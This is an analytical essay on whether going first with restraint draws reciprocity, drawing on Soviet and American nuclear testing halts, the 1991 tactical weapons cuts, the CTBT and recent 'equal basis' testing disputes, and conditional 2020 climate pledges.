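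The Soviet halt lasted nearly nineteen months and did not stop American testing. By Batenin's count, the United States held 26 tests in that time. The halt did help open the subject of inspection, which Soviet governments had resisted for decades. While it lasted, American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, ran seismic instruments about 180 miles from the main Soviet test site. Gorbachev said the halt had shown that a total ban was possible and could be verified. The evidence for this was weaker than it could have been, because the scientists could not test how well their station would record the new Soviet explosion. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests* that the Soviet authorities had told them to switch off their equipment for at least three days before testing resumed.

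Before his October 1986 summit with Gorbachev in Iceland, Reagan also promised to submit two unratified testing treaties from the 1970s to the Senate, although they would take effect only after the two sides agreed on verification. In September 1987 the two governments announced full negotiations on testing, to begin by 1 December. By then the Soviet Union had held 16 tests since ending its moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*, so it no longer needed to pause testing to keep the issue under discussion.

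Gorbachev's failure is only partial evidence against Osgood's strategy. Gorbachev kept going without a response, as Osgood advised, but he repeated one large step and asked for the same step in return. Osgood recommended small, varied steps without a specific demand.

### Eight days in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use on or near a battlefield) from around the world and destroy most of them, keeping a small force in Europe. He also removed nuclear weapons from surface ships and took strategic bombers off alert. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2012), by the end of the next day no American bomber was on alert, for the first time in over thirty years.

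Bush reduced his risk by telephoning Gorbachev before his announcement. Gorbachev was cautious but positive, and agreed that Bush could publicly express optimism about the Soviet response (Koch, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, 2018). Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that civilian officials at the Pentagon also insisted on storing a significant share of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles as a fallback. The United States did not decide to retire them until 2010.

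Gorbachev answered on 5 October, eight days after Bush's speech. The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that his cuts, if he carried them out, would destroy almost 75 percent of Soviet tactical warheads. He also promised to reduce strategic warheads to 5,000, which was 1,000 fewer than the recently signed START treaty allowed, and to take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. Another American intelligence document, The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991), noted that Soviet forces had already deactivated some of those missiles. Gorbachev also declared a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Bush announced further measures on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, responded the next day.

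Bush challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps but did not make the American cuts depend on them, so the cuts would have gone ahead even if Moscow had done nothing. The United States would then have had fewer weapons to guard but no Soviet reductions in return.

NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons. The number is uncertain because the promises were not legally binding and included no means of verification. In November 1991 the CIA already doubted that Gorbachev could carry out his pledges and expected Moscow to ask for American help. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, expressed concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. Without inspections or an agreed count, outsiders could not tell whether he was right. But adding verification would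 have delayed the pledges, because negotiating inspections would have taken much longer than eight days, and by the end of December the Soviet Union no longer existed.

### Would the rivals have moved anyway?

A skeptic can explain both successes without Osgood's theory, by arguing that the rivals matched the first step because they already wanted the same thing. In 1963 Kennedy feared a nuclear-armed China, Khrushchev feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had increased both governments' interest in a treaty. Harriman thought Khrushchev also wanted a test ban to isolate Beijing. Sokov and Potter write that Moscow's reasons for responding in 1991 were close to Washington's. In 1985 the two governments wanted different things, and the first step failed.

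The skeptic is right that a first step works only if the two sides share an interest. But even then a first step can still be needed, as the assurance game shows. Moscow had turned down an atmospheric ban in 1962, although both sides already worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. Similarly, the National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) notes that Bush took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Shared interests alone had not produced either result, so an explanation also has to cover what changed.

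Too much changed at once in 1963 to isolate the effect of Kennedy's speech. Besides the missile crisis, the Soviet quarrel with China had deepened, and talks on a comprehensive ban had failed again. Kennedy and Khrushchev had exchanged secret letters, and the American editor Norman Cousins had met Khrushchev several times to help break the deadlock over inspections. By the time Kennedy spoke, the leaders had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow. His speech probably made those talks easier, but they would have taken place without it.

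The evidence that going first had an effect is stronger for 1991. Gorbachev had wanted cuts of this kind for years, and he made them eight days after Bush acted, in many of the same categories of weapons. The failed coup against him that August also gave him a reason to act, and the CIA thought the speed and scope of his response owed much to his need to reassert himself as a leader. But he could have reasserted himself in many other ways, and Bush's announcement most likely determined when he made the cuts and which weapons he chose.

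These three cases alone cannot separate the two explanations, because the rival matched the first step only in the two cases where it shared an interest in doing so. A case with a strong shared interest and no first step would be a useful comparison, but dated internal records would be better. The memorandum of December 1986 shows that Soviet officials were already planning to resume testing before the American explosion they later blamed. A similar Soviet record from June 1963 could show whether Khrushchev had decided to stop building bombers before he read Kennedy's speech.

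## The testing halt since 1992 and the threats to it now

On 5 October 1991 Gorbachev promised to halt nuclear testing for a year. Russia inherited the promise and kept extending it. France stopped testing in April 1992 and the United States that autumn. These governments signed no agreement with one another at the time, and no treaty in force bans all underground testing. Yet apart from one French interruption, their halts have lasted more than ten times as long as the moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

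### Moscow, Paris and Washington stop in turn

When Gorbachev promised in 1991 to stop nuclear testing, he gave up little that he could still use. The last Soviet test, on 24 October 1990 on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, consisted of eight charges with a combined yield of 70 kilotons, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, a Romanian news report. Ten months later Nursultan Nazarbayev, the president of Kazakhstan, closed the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk after more than two years of local protest. Russian officials sometimes date the moratorium from 1990, the year of the last test, rather than 1991, as the foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova did in Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний*.

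France announced in April 1992 that it would suspend its nuclear tests for the rest of the year, and presented this as an example for other countries. President Bush wanted to continue American testing, but Congress did not. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached a testing halt to a spending bill that also funded a large particle accelerator in Texas. Bush objected to the halt but signed the bill on 2 October 1992, a month before the presidential election. The last American test had taken place nine days earlier. Britain held its tests in Nevada, so the law stopped British testing too.

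The law banned all American tests until July 1993 and then allowed up to fifteen, mostly to make warheads safer, through September 1996. After that, it banned testing "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted".

The lapse condition is about as broad as it could be. A nuclear test by any foreign state would meet it, even one by an ally or a country that has no dispute with the United States, and Congress neither set a minimum yield nor defined a nuclear test. But lifting the ban would only permit testing; the president would still have to want a test, and Congress would have to fund it.

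### When other countries tested

On 3 July 1993 President Clinton decided not to use the fifteen tests for the time being. He extended the halt to September 1994, on condition that no other nation tested first. If one did, he would ask Congress to approve tests and have the Energy Department prepare for them.

China, which had never joined the halt, tested on 5 October. Clinton ordered the Energy Department to prepare for a test, as he had said he would. But he did not test, and in March 1994 he extended the halt by another year. Talks on a permanent ban had begun that January, and an American explosion could have wrecked them. China carried out six more tests over the next three years and declared its own moratorium at the end of July 1996.

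In June 1995 France's new president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of up to eight nuclear tests, partly to certify a new warhead and partly to collect data that would let France rely on simulation afterward. Clinton responded on 11 August by announcing that the United States would seek a treaty banning even the smallest nuclear explosions. Consumers also boycotted French wine, and protesters in Tahiti set fire to the airport. France broke its moratorium with six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, then stopped for good.

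India tested on 11 May 1998, which met the 1992 law's condition for ending the American ban on testing. Pakistan tested later that month, and North Korea tested six times between October 2006 and September 2017. By the wording of the law, the ban ended in 1998 and the law has not barred an American president from testing since, although few people seem to know this.

| Foreign tests | Did they meet an American condition? | American response |
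|---|---|---|
| China, October 1993 | Yes, Clinton's condition of July 1993 | Preparations, then a longer halt |
| France, 1995–1996 | Not the law's, which applied only from October 1996 | Support for a stricter ban |
| India and Pakistan, May 1998 | Yes, the law's | Sanctions, no test |
| North Korea, 2006–2017 | The ban had already lapsed | Sanctions, no test |

### Why nobody answered with a test

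The United States had the most to lose from a general return to testing. It had conducted 1,030 tests by 1992, the Soviet Union had conducted 715, and China had conducted 45 by the end of its program. One more Chinese explosion hardly reduced that lead, whereas a new round of testing by everyone would have helped the countries with the least data. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that American experts still think other nations would follow an American test and get a chance to catch up. Killian made much the same argument in 1958.

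The American lead in test data explains American restraint better than it explains China's. If a halt preserves the leader's advantage, China, with only 45 tests, should be the first to leave it. China may have stayed because it cared more about its diplomatic standing, or because it had learned enough from its last test series for the small arsenal it then wanted.

Simulation made the halt easier to keep. American laboratories now take old warheads apart, run computer models against the records of past tests, and use powerful lasers to recreate some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion. They also hold *subcritical* experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratory directors report every year on whether the stockpile needs a test. But most of this program came after 1992, so it cannot explain why Congress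 stopped testing. Simulation also works best for countries with many past tests to check their models against, which reinforces the leader's advantage.

Sanctions were a better way to punish North Korea for its 2006 nuclear test than an American test in Nevada would have been. An American test would have done little to hurt North Korea and would have given Russia and China a reason to resume testing. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of the North Korean test.

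The most convincing explanation for the halt is that for three decades no major nuclear power wanted to test badly enough to accept the blame for going first. If so, the conditions about foreign tests had very little effect. The foreign tests that met them were ones the United States could ignore, and no major rival had yet seemed to be gaining from secret tests.

### A treaty waiting for nine states

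The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, anywhere and for any purpose. It was negotiated in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, at a conference that required unanimous agreement. India blocked the text in August 1996, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, calls this an unusual end to the negotiations.

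The treaty takes effect only once 44 named countries with nuclear weapons or nuclear technology have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it. Even if each had an independent 95 percent chance of doing so, there would be only about a 10 percent chance that all 44 would ratify. According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, 188 states have signed the treaty and 179 have ratified it, including 35 of the required 44. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

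Countries adopted separate moratoria without waiting for the treaty to take effect, so this entry condition has not done its usual harm. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since. India and Pakistan, which rejected the treaty, have both observed their own moratoria since 1998. That is fairly good evidence of a norm, though neither country had much to gain from provoking the other into another round of testing.

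International law also supports the norm, because it obliges countries that have signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect. In 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council stated that a nuclear test would defeat the purpose of the CTBT (Arms Control Association, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, 2026). But the obligation ends once a country makes clear that it will not join, and the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification. An American lawyer could therefore argue that the United States is free to test, although it has never withdrawn its signature.

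The CTBTO, the organization set up to run the treaty, has built most of its monitoring network. The full design has 337 facilities that detect tremors, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Robert Floyd, the organization's head, told Черненко in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that more than 90 percent of the network was ready. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and still sends their data to Vienna.

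Construction of the monitoring network began in 1997, so it cannot have kept Clinton from answering China's 1993 test with an American one. In 2006 the network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. But until the treaty takes effect, no country has to share data from its stations, and nobody can demand an on-site inspection. In November 2026 some 250 experts, including Russians, rehearsed such an inspection in the Namibian desert, with people from the organization's staff and member states playing the government under suspicion.

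### Matching others "on an equal basis"

Putin signed the law withdrawing Russia's ratification in November 2023. His government said it wanted the same status as the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and promised not to test as long as the United States did not. The Soviet government made nearly the same promise in August 1959, except that French tests could also have released it from that one.

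At the end of October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so all the time without nuclear explosions. Some observers therefore thought Trump meant missiles, which the military does test and Russia had been testing that month. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions.

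Trump's own reason was broader. According to MK.ru's *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026), he said that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were all testing, and that he did not want the United States to be the only country not doing so. Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* objects that none of the five official nuclear powers has tested since the mid-1990s. That is true of admitted or proven tests, but Trump was talking about secret ones.

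On 5 November Putin told his ministries and intelligence services to gather information and make proposals on whether to start preparing for tests. Kommersant has since described a firmer instruction to get the site on Novaya Zemlya ready just in case. Putin also repeated that Russia would have to respond if the United States or another signatory of the treaty held large-scale nuclear tests, as translated in *موسكو تتوعد بإجراءات مضادة مناسبة*, a report by Egypt's Shorouk News.

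Tests by North Korea, India or Pakistan would not meet the condition, because those countries have not signed the treaty, but a Chinese or French test would. The term "large-scale" might also exclude a very small American explosion. Yet in November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian ambassador in Vienna, spoke of "appropriate and proportionate countermeasures" to tests by any country, according to Digi24. Moscow has left itself free to decide after a test whether the condition has been met, as it did with French tests in 1960.

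For three and a half months, the American government did not explain publicly what it meant by "equal basis". On 17 February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said the United States would not return to huge atmospheric explosions but would respond to "a prior standard" set by China or Russia. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Yeaw gave no date and left the decision to Trump.

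### A tremor in June 2020

Yeaw also gave details of an accusation that another American official had made in Geneva earlier that month. At 09:18 GMT on 22 June 2020, instruments in Kazakhstan recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw placed it at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site in Xinjiang, and saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He thought China had set off a nuclear device in a large underground cavity to muffle the blast. China called the accusation "outright lies" and said the United States wanted an excuse to test.

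The evidence available to outsiders does not settle the matter. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no conclusive sign of an explosion and no unusual activity in satellite pictures of the site. Floyd said that his organization had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that its network can detect only explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. His statement does not rule out a smaller or muffled test by China. Yeaw replied by calling a treaty "a fig leaf" if its monitors cannot detect such tests.

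*The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, describes the data from the network and other civilian instruments as inconclusive. The association campaigns for the treaty and has an interest in that conclusion, but Kimball conceded that China might have tested and that the network may be unable to tell a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake.

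Even if Yeaw is right, the size of the explosion is very uncertain. Seismologists who studied Soviet tests in Kazakhstan found that magnitude there was roughly 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons of a bomb packed tightly in rock. By that formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes. If a cavity made the explosion look 70 times smaller than it was, the true yield was almost 400 tonnes. With the factor of 200 that Kistiakowsky gave Eisenhower, it was about 1,100 tonnes. These figures are rough because the formula comes from much larger explosions, but the yield would still vary widely depending on how much a cavity muffled the explosion.

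The accusation is easier to check than the American claims of 1959, which rested on secret and partly mistaken earthquake counts. Yeaw gave a time, a place and a magnitude, so others could look for the same event in their own records. But the accusation came very late. In the repeated game described earlier, with three-month rounds and the same payoffs, a response 23 rounds after a breach deters only a party that discounts future payoffs by no more than about 11 percent a year, and few governments are that patient.

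In September 2026 the United States set off an underground explosion in Nevada to imitate a muffled nuclear test, using chemical explosives and radioactive tracers but no nuclear material that could explode. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment* links the explosion directly to the claim about 2020. An official quoted in Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* said that workers had prepared a very large cavity about 300 meters down. Better data on such cavities would narrow the range of yields. It would also make a future accusation more credible, which would help Washington either to save the halt or to justify leaving it.

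### What counts as a test

The treaty bans any "nuclear explosion", but its negotiators left the term undefined after a long argument in which several nuclear powers asked for small exceptions. The United States at first wanted to allow explosions equivalent to up to four pounds of TNT. Clinton's decision in August 1995 settled the argument in favor of *zero yield*, meaning that no explosion may involve a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. Kimball says that all five official nuclear powers understand the treaty this way.

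The physical line between a subcritical experiment and a nuclear explosion is clear. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. In a subcritical experiment, each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, so the chain reaction dies out. At an average of 0.95, for example, a chain ends after about 20 fissions. A nuclear explosion requires an average above 1. At 1.05, the chain keeps growing, and after 200 steps the number of fissions per step is about 17,000 times what it was at the start.

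However, the two can look identical from outside. Both may take place in a sealed chamber deep underground, with most of the energy coming from chemical explosives, and satellites and distant seismographs cannot count neutrons. A country that slightly crossed the line could sincerely believe that its rivals had done the same, or it could lie about having crossed it. The United States crossed it during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, when it secretly released nuclear energy in what it called laboratory experiments.

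Such tests also give a rival that conducts them a limited advantage. An explosion of a few tonnes can help show whether a warhead would stay safe in an accident and whether a computer model is accurate, but it could not prove that a new hydrogen bomb works at full yield.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account of its own conduct | No nuclear explosion since 1992 | Keeps its moratorium | Denies the alleged 2020 test |
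| Complaint about others | China and Russia test secretly at low yield | American plans threaten the moratorium | Washington is inventing a pretext |
| Stated ground for testing | Others' tests | A test by the United States or another signatory | None announced |
| Status under the CTBT | Signed | Signed, ratification withdrawn | Signed |

### How two matching rules can end a halt

An "equal basis" policy sounds like tit-for-tat, and in one way it is milder than the 1992 law. Under that law, a foreign test lifts the whole American ban, whereas Yeaw promised a response about the same size as the foreign test. A proportionate response should be less likely to lead to escalation, but it works only if both sides agree on what they are matching.

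Suppose that in 2020 China conducted a subcritical experiment or set off chemical explosives, and that the United States sincerely mistakes this for a nuclear test. The United States responds with a low-yield nuclear explosion, believing it has only matched China. Russia does not accept that China tested, so it sees the first American nuclear explosion since 1992 and tests in turn. China now faces tests by both of its larger rivals. The halt has ended even though every government followed a rule of testing only in response to what it believed was another country's test.

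Uncertainty about the yield makes escalation worse. If the true figure was 5 tonnes and Washington matched 1,100, its test would be more than 200 times larger than China's, though it would believe it had only caught up. Russia would then respond to the American explosion. If each government slightly exceeded what it observed, tests would keep growing, just as contributions in the public goods experiments kept shrinking when participants gave slightly less than others.

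The American argument for resuming tests is a serious one. If China and Russia learn from explosions that the network cannot detect, the halt restrains only the party that keeps it, and continued patience rewards cheating. The State Department had already accused Russia of low-yield tests in 2024, so the complaint rests on more than a single seismic event. But an American test would be a weak remedy. It would teach American scientists relatively little, because they can draw on more than a thousand earlier ones, and it would free China and Russia to test openly at yields from which they would learn far more. Forgiving a small and doubtful breach, as a generous strategy does, harms the United States less than it would harm a country that was behind.

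Russia has a fair point that the United States has threatened to end a testing halt that it cannot prove anyone has broken. But Russia's promise not to test first is less reassuring than it sounds, because it does little to restrain Russia if the United States seems likely to test first. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 while under an almost identical pledge, and in December 1986 Soviet officials recommended using an American test as the occasion for a return to testing that they had already planned.

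China has the strongest claim to have sacrificed something by stopping, since it had run far fewer tests than either rival. For the same reason, it would gain the most from secret tests, and its arsenal is growing quickly. Beijing has publicly refused to negotiate a three-way treaty. Its flat denials of secret testing may be true, but they include no evidence that Washington could check.

Instruments close to the experiments could measure what distant seismographs cannot. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the nuclear powers let one another place radiation detectors at their subcritical experiments. Kimball wants similar measures at the former test sites. These would let each government check whether the others' current experiments are subcritical without waiting for the treaty to take effect, though they would not reveal what happened in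 2020.

In the autumn of 2026, American and Chinese officials were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, which China had proposed first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) describes the Trump administration as pushing for the visits too. The visits under discussion were to weapons laboratories, where visitors could learn something about a country's program but could not find out what was happening in a tunnel at Lop Nur.

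On 19 November Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the text published by Xinhua, does not mention testing. By the end of November none of the three had announced a nuclear explosion, and Trump had neither set a date for an American test nor withdrawn his order.

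## Climate targets that rise if other countries do more

Around the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, several rich parties, including the European Union, offered to raise their climate targets if other countries did more. Negotiators had hoped for a treaty to follow the Kyoto Protocol's first round of targets, which were due to expire in 2012. They left with a short political accord, and each government then sent the United Nations its own target for 2020.

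The UN climate secretariat's list, *Quantified economy-wide emissions targets for 2020*, includes a European Union offer to cut emissions by 30 percent if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and developing countries contributed "adequately". The offer did not set a number for either term.

| Party | Basic target for 2020 | Higher target | Condition for the higher target | Target in the end |
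|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% below 1990 | 30% | A global agreement with comparable cuts by developed countries and adequate efforts by developing ones | 20% |
| Australia | 5% below 2000 | 15% or 25% | Detailed criteria for each step | 5% |
| Norway | 30% below 1990 | 40% | A global agreement in which major emitters accept cuts in line with a 2°C limit | 30% |
| New Zealand | None at first | 10–20% below 1990 | A global agreement that passes five tests, including comparable efforts by developed countries | 5% below 1990 |
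| Japan | None | 25% below 1990 | A fair framework and ambitious targets that include all major economies | 3.8% below 2005 |

None of the five adopted its higher target for 2020. Japan and New Zealand had named no basic target, so their pledges depended entirely on the agreement they wanted, and without it they were free to promise almost anything. In 2013 New Zealand settled on an unconditional 5 percent cut and left its higher offer open. Japan's new target allowed slightly more emissions than in 1990. Japan had shut down its nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, so the weaker target had more to do with its own power supply than with other countries' pledges.

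Each government judged whether its own condition had been met. The European Commission, the Union's executive, concluded in 2010 that other countries had not met the European condition, and the condition's wording supported that conclusion. The United States had offered to cut emissions to about 17 percent below their 2005 level, which is only about 4 percent below the 1990 level. Norway and New Zealand could argue that the world's pledges were too small to meet the 2°C limit. The Climate Change Authority's *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014), by an independent body that advised the Australian government, cites a UN estimate that the pledges for 2020 fell 8 to 12 billion tonnes short of the cuts needed to make staying below that limit likely.

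The European Union's emissions still fell to more than 30 percent below their 1990 level by 2020. The pandemic explains part of that, but emissions had already fallen by more than 20 percent before it. The promise the Union had withheld was therefore much less demanding than it had looked in 2009, and the Union gained nothing by withholding it.

The conditions also referred to one another. Suppose Europe will go to 30 percent if Norway, Japan and Australia choose their higher targets, and each of those three sets the same condition for the rest. All four can then raise their targets together with every condition met, but they can also all stay where they are. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, attribute free riding to most plans under the Paris Agreement being unconditional. They propose binding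 offers that depend on one another, like those Reischmann tested in the laboratory. The Copenhagen pledges were conditional too, but unlike in that proposal, nobody had the job of comparing the offers and declaring that they fit together.

### Australia's published criteria

Australia set out its conditions in unusual detail. Parliament of Australia's *Australia's 2020 target policy* lists separate criteria for emissions cuts of more than 5 percent, of 15 percent and of 25 percent. Some criteria refer to the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. In February 2014 the Climate Change Authority published its opinion on whether the world had met the criteria.

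| Step | Main criteria | The Authority's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond 5% | Clear targets from advanced economies and clear action by China and India; credible commitments; clear rules on accounting and carbon markets | Met |
| 15% | An international agreement; a path to 510–540 ppm; advanced economies together 15–25% below 1990; verifiable action by major developing economies | Unclear |
| 25% | Global action capable of 450 ppm or lower; advanced economies together at least 25% below 1990; major developing economies at least 20% below their projected level; a global peak by 2020 | Not met |

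For the lowest step, the Authority pointed out that all major emitters had by then named goals for 2020, and that a 2011 conference in Durban had set up a system for measuring and reporting them. The 15 percent step was a close call, and the Authority accepted that reasonable readers could disagree about it. Most studies projected about 550 ppm, just outside the range, and a combined cut by developed countries of 12 to 18 percent.

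Several industry groups, including the Business Council of Australia, argued that other countries had not met even the criteria for going beyond 5 percent. They said that major developing economies had made no substantial commitments and that advanced economies had not matched Australia's. The Authority replied that these requirements applied only to the 15 and 25 percent targets, and the text of the criteria supports this reading. It also corrected a common belief that the criteria required a legally binding treaty.

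"Comparable" was the hardest word to apply. The American target of 17 percent below 2005 was equivalent to 20 percent below 2000, but the same 17 percent cut from 2005 would have put Australia only 10 percent below 2000. An Australian target of either 10 or 20 percent below 2000 could therefore match the American one, depending on whether both countries' cuts were measured from 2005 or 2000. Australia's range looked weak when measured by emissions per person, but fairly ambitious against projected growth.

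The Authority recommended 15 percent, plus a further cut equal to the surplus Australia had built up under its first Kyoto target. In his *Statement* (2014) on the release of the report, the Authority's chair, Bernie Fraser, called this a responsible answer to climate change. The law also required the Authority to weigh costs, fairness and the world's remaining emissions budget, so the recommendation did not depend on the criteria alone.

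By then Australia had a new government under Tony Abbott, who had campaigned on repealing a tax on large polluters. AFP's *Climate body says Australia emissions target 'not credible'* (2014) reports that his government had already introduced legislation to abolish the Climate Change Authority. The Authority noted that Australia had undertaken to tell other countries by 30 April 2014 whether it would raise its target. International Business Times' *Australia Not Committing To 15% Carbon Emission Reduction Target Despite CCA Review* reports that the government said it would stay at 5 percent. In a later report the Authority repeated that other countries had met the conditions for Australia to go some way beyond 5 percent, but the target again stayed the same.

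The conditions for a 25 percent cut had not been met, so Australia was not obliged to make one. The only official body that checked thought the conditions for going beyond 5 percent had been met, but the government ignored this.

Even so, the government had not clearly broken its word. Its policy was not to go beyond 5 percent until other countries had met the criteria, and it did not promise to go further once they had. The pledge sent to the United Nations offered cuts of "up to 15%", so 6 percent would have satisfied it. The American moratorium offer of 1958 similarly allowed the United States to resume testing if the Soviet Union tested, but the United States kept its halt even after a Soviet test. Not using that permission meant more restraint than the offer required, whereas in Australia it meant smaller emissions cuts.

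The difference matters to other countries. They can still obtain the higher target by doing more if they have not yet met a condition. But if they have met it and the government does nothing, doing more will not raise the target, and they have reason to trust the next offer less. Australia could have avoided this with a law that raised the target automatically once the Authority found that others had met the criteria, although a new parliament could have repealed that law too.

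### Why an offer might draw effort from others

A promise to cut emissions further if other countries do more will lead them to act only if they believe it will be kept. The extra cut must also be worth more to them than the effort required of them in return, and their governments must be able to win enough support for that effort from their own voters and industries.

Other countries often gain little when one country raises its target. Australia produced 1.3 percent of the world's emissions in 2009, so raising its target from a 5 percent cut to a 25 percent cut would have lowered the global total by about a quarter of one percent. The European Union produced 10.9 percent, and the extra ten points it offered would have lowered the total by little more than 1 percent. China produced 22 percent and had far lower incomes than Europe, so it was unlikely to accept tighter limits in return for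 the EU's extra cut alone.

A bargain to cut emissions can be worthwhile for several countries even if it would not be for two. Suppose cutting one unit of emissions costs a country 1 and benefits every country, including itself, by 0.3. If a leader and one other country each cut 10 units, each pays 10 and receives 6, so both lose. If three countries match the leader, all four pay 10 and receive 12. But the leader has to insist on all three, because if it goes ahead with only two, the leader and those two lose 1 each while the country that stays out gains 9. A single refusal is therefore enough to make the offer fail.

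Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, tested such offers in a public goods game where one leader could promise to give more if three followers did. They found that the promise may help if it is credible and carrying it out makes a substantial difference to the followers' welfare. Both effects were significant only when the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains. Australia's offer was not very credible, because a new government had no wish to make the cut, and the cut was too small to make much difference to other countries. Europe's offer was larger and probably more credible, but nobody knows whether other governments thought the Union would benefit more than they would.

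Two months before the 2015 Paris climate conference, *Nature* published *Price carbon — I will if you will*, by David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft. The paper proposed that governments negotiate one carbon price for all countries instead of a separate target for each. In a simple version, each government names the price it would accept, and the lowest price named applies to all. A government that raises its proposal from $20 to $40 a tonne pays more only if all the others do too. If it raises a separate national target, it bears the full cost even if the others do no more.

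Laboratory negotiations support this reasoning. People with different costs and benefits cooperated more when they bargained over a uniform commitment than when each made an individual one. This was true with and without outside enforcement, though enforcement helped the uniform commitment most. A single price would also have avoided the Australian argument over base years. But under the simple rule the least willing country sets the price for everyone, so poorer countries would probably need compensation to accept a high one. A government could also quietly offset its carbon price, for example by subsidizing fuel.

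### Do voters want to match other countries?

If governments answer to voters, reciprocity also depends on public opinion. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, examined surveys from 26 countries. One 2009 survey asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether their own side should do as much as it could against climate change, even if others did less, or only as much as others did. On average, 79 percent chose as much as possible, ranging from 61 percent in Turkey to 92 percent in Portugal. In a World Bank poll in 16 countries, 86 percent wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement at Copenhagen, while 8 percent wanted it to act only if the others did.

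Support for unconditional climate action was at least as high among survey respondents who expected higher energy prices as among those who did not. This partly addresses the concern that people can favor climate action in a survey without wanting to pay for it.

Tingley and Tomz gave 708 American adults five scenarios, in which most other countries made a large or small increase in their fossil fuel use, made a large or small cut, or changed nothing. The respondents chose what the United States should do on a scale from −100 (a large increase in its own use) to 100 (a large cut). The average answer was 53 when other countries changed nothing, 64 when they made small cuts and more than 70 when they made large ones. The average did not fall when other countries burned more. Some respondents wanted the United States to burn more too, but about as many wanted it to make up for the damage by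 cutting more.

The respondents were volunteers from a website for paid online tasks; 53 percent were Democrats and 25 percent were Republicans. That skew probably raised the scores. It is less likely to have produced the asymmetry, because Republicans also did not lower their scores when other countries burned more.

These answers fit an increase condition better than a lapse condition. Many people would support doing more when others do more, but very few would support a threat to pollute in retaliation. When Americans were asked about a country that had promised to burn less fossil fuel but was burning much more, only 3 percent wanted their own country to burn more in response, while 37 percent wanted to cut off trade with it. Support for cutting off trade was 51 percent if the country was also breaking a treaty.

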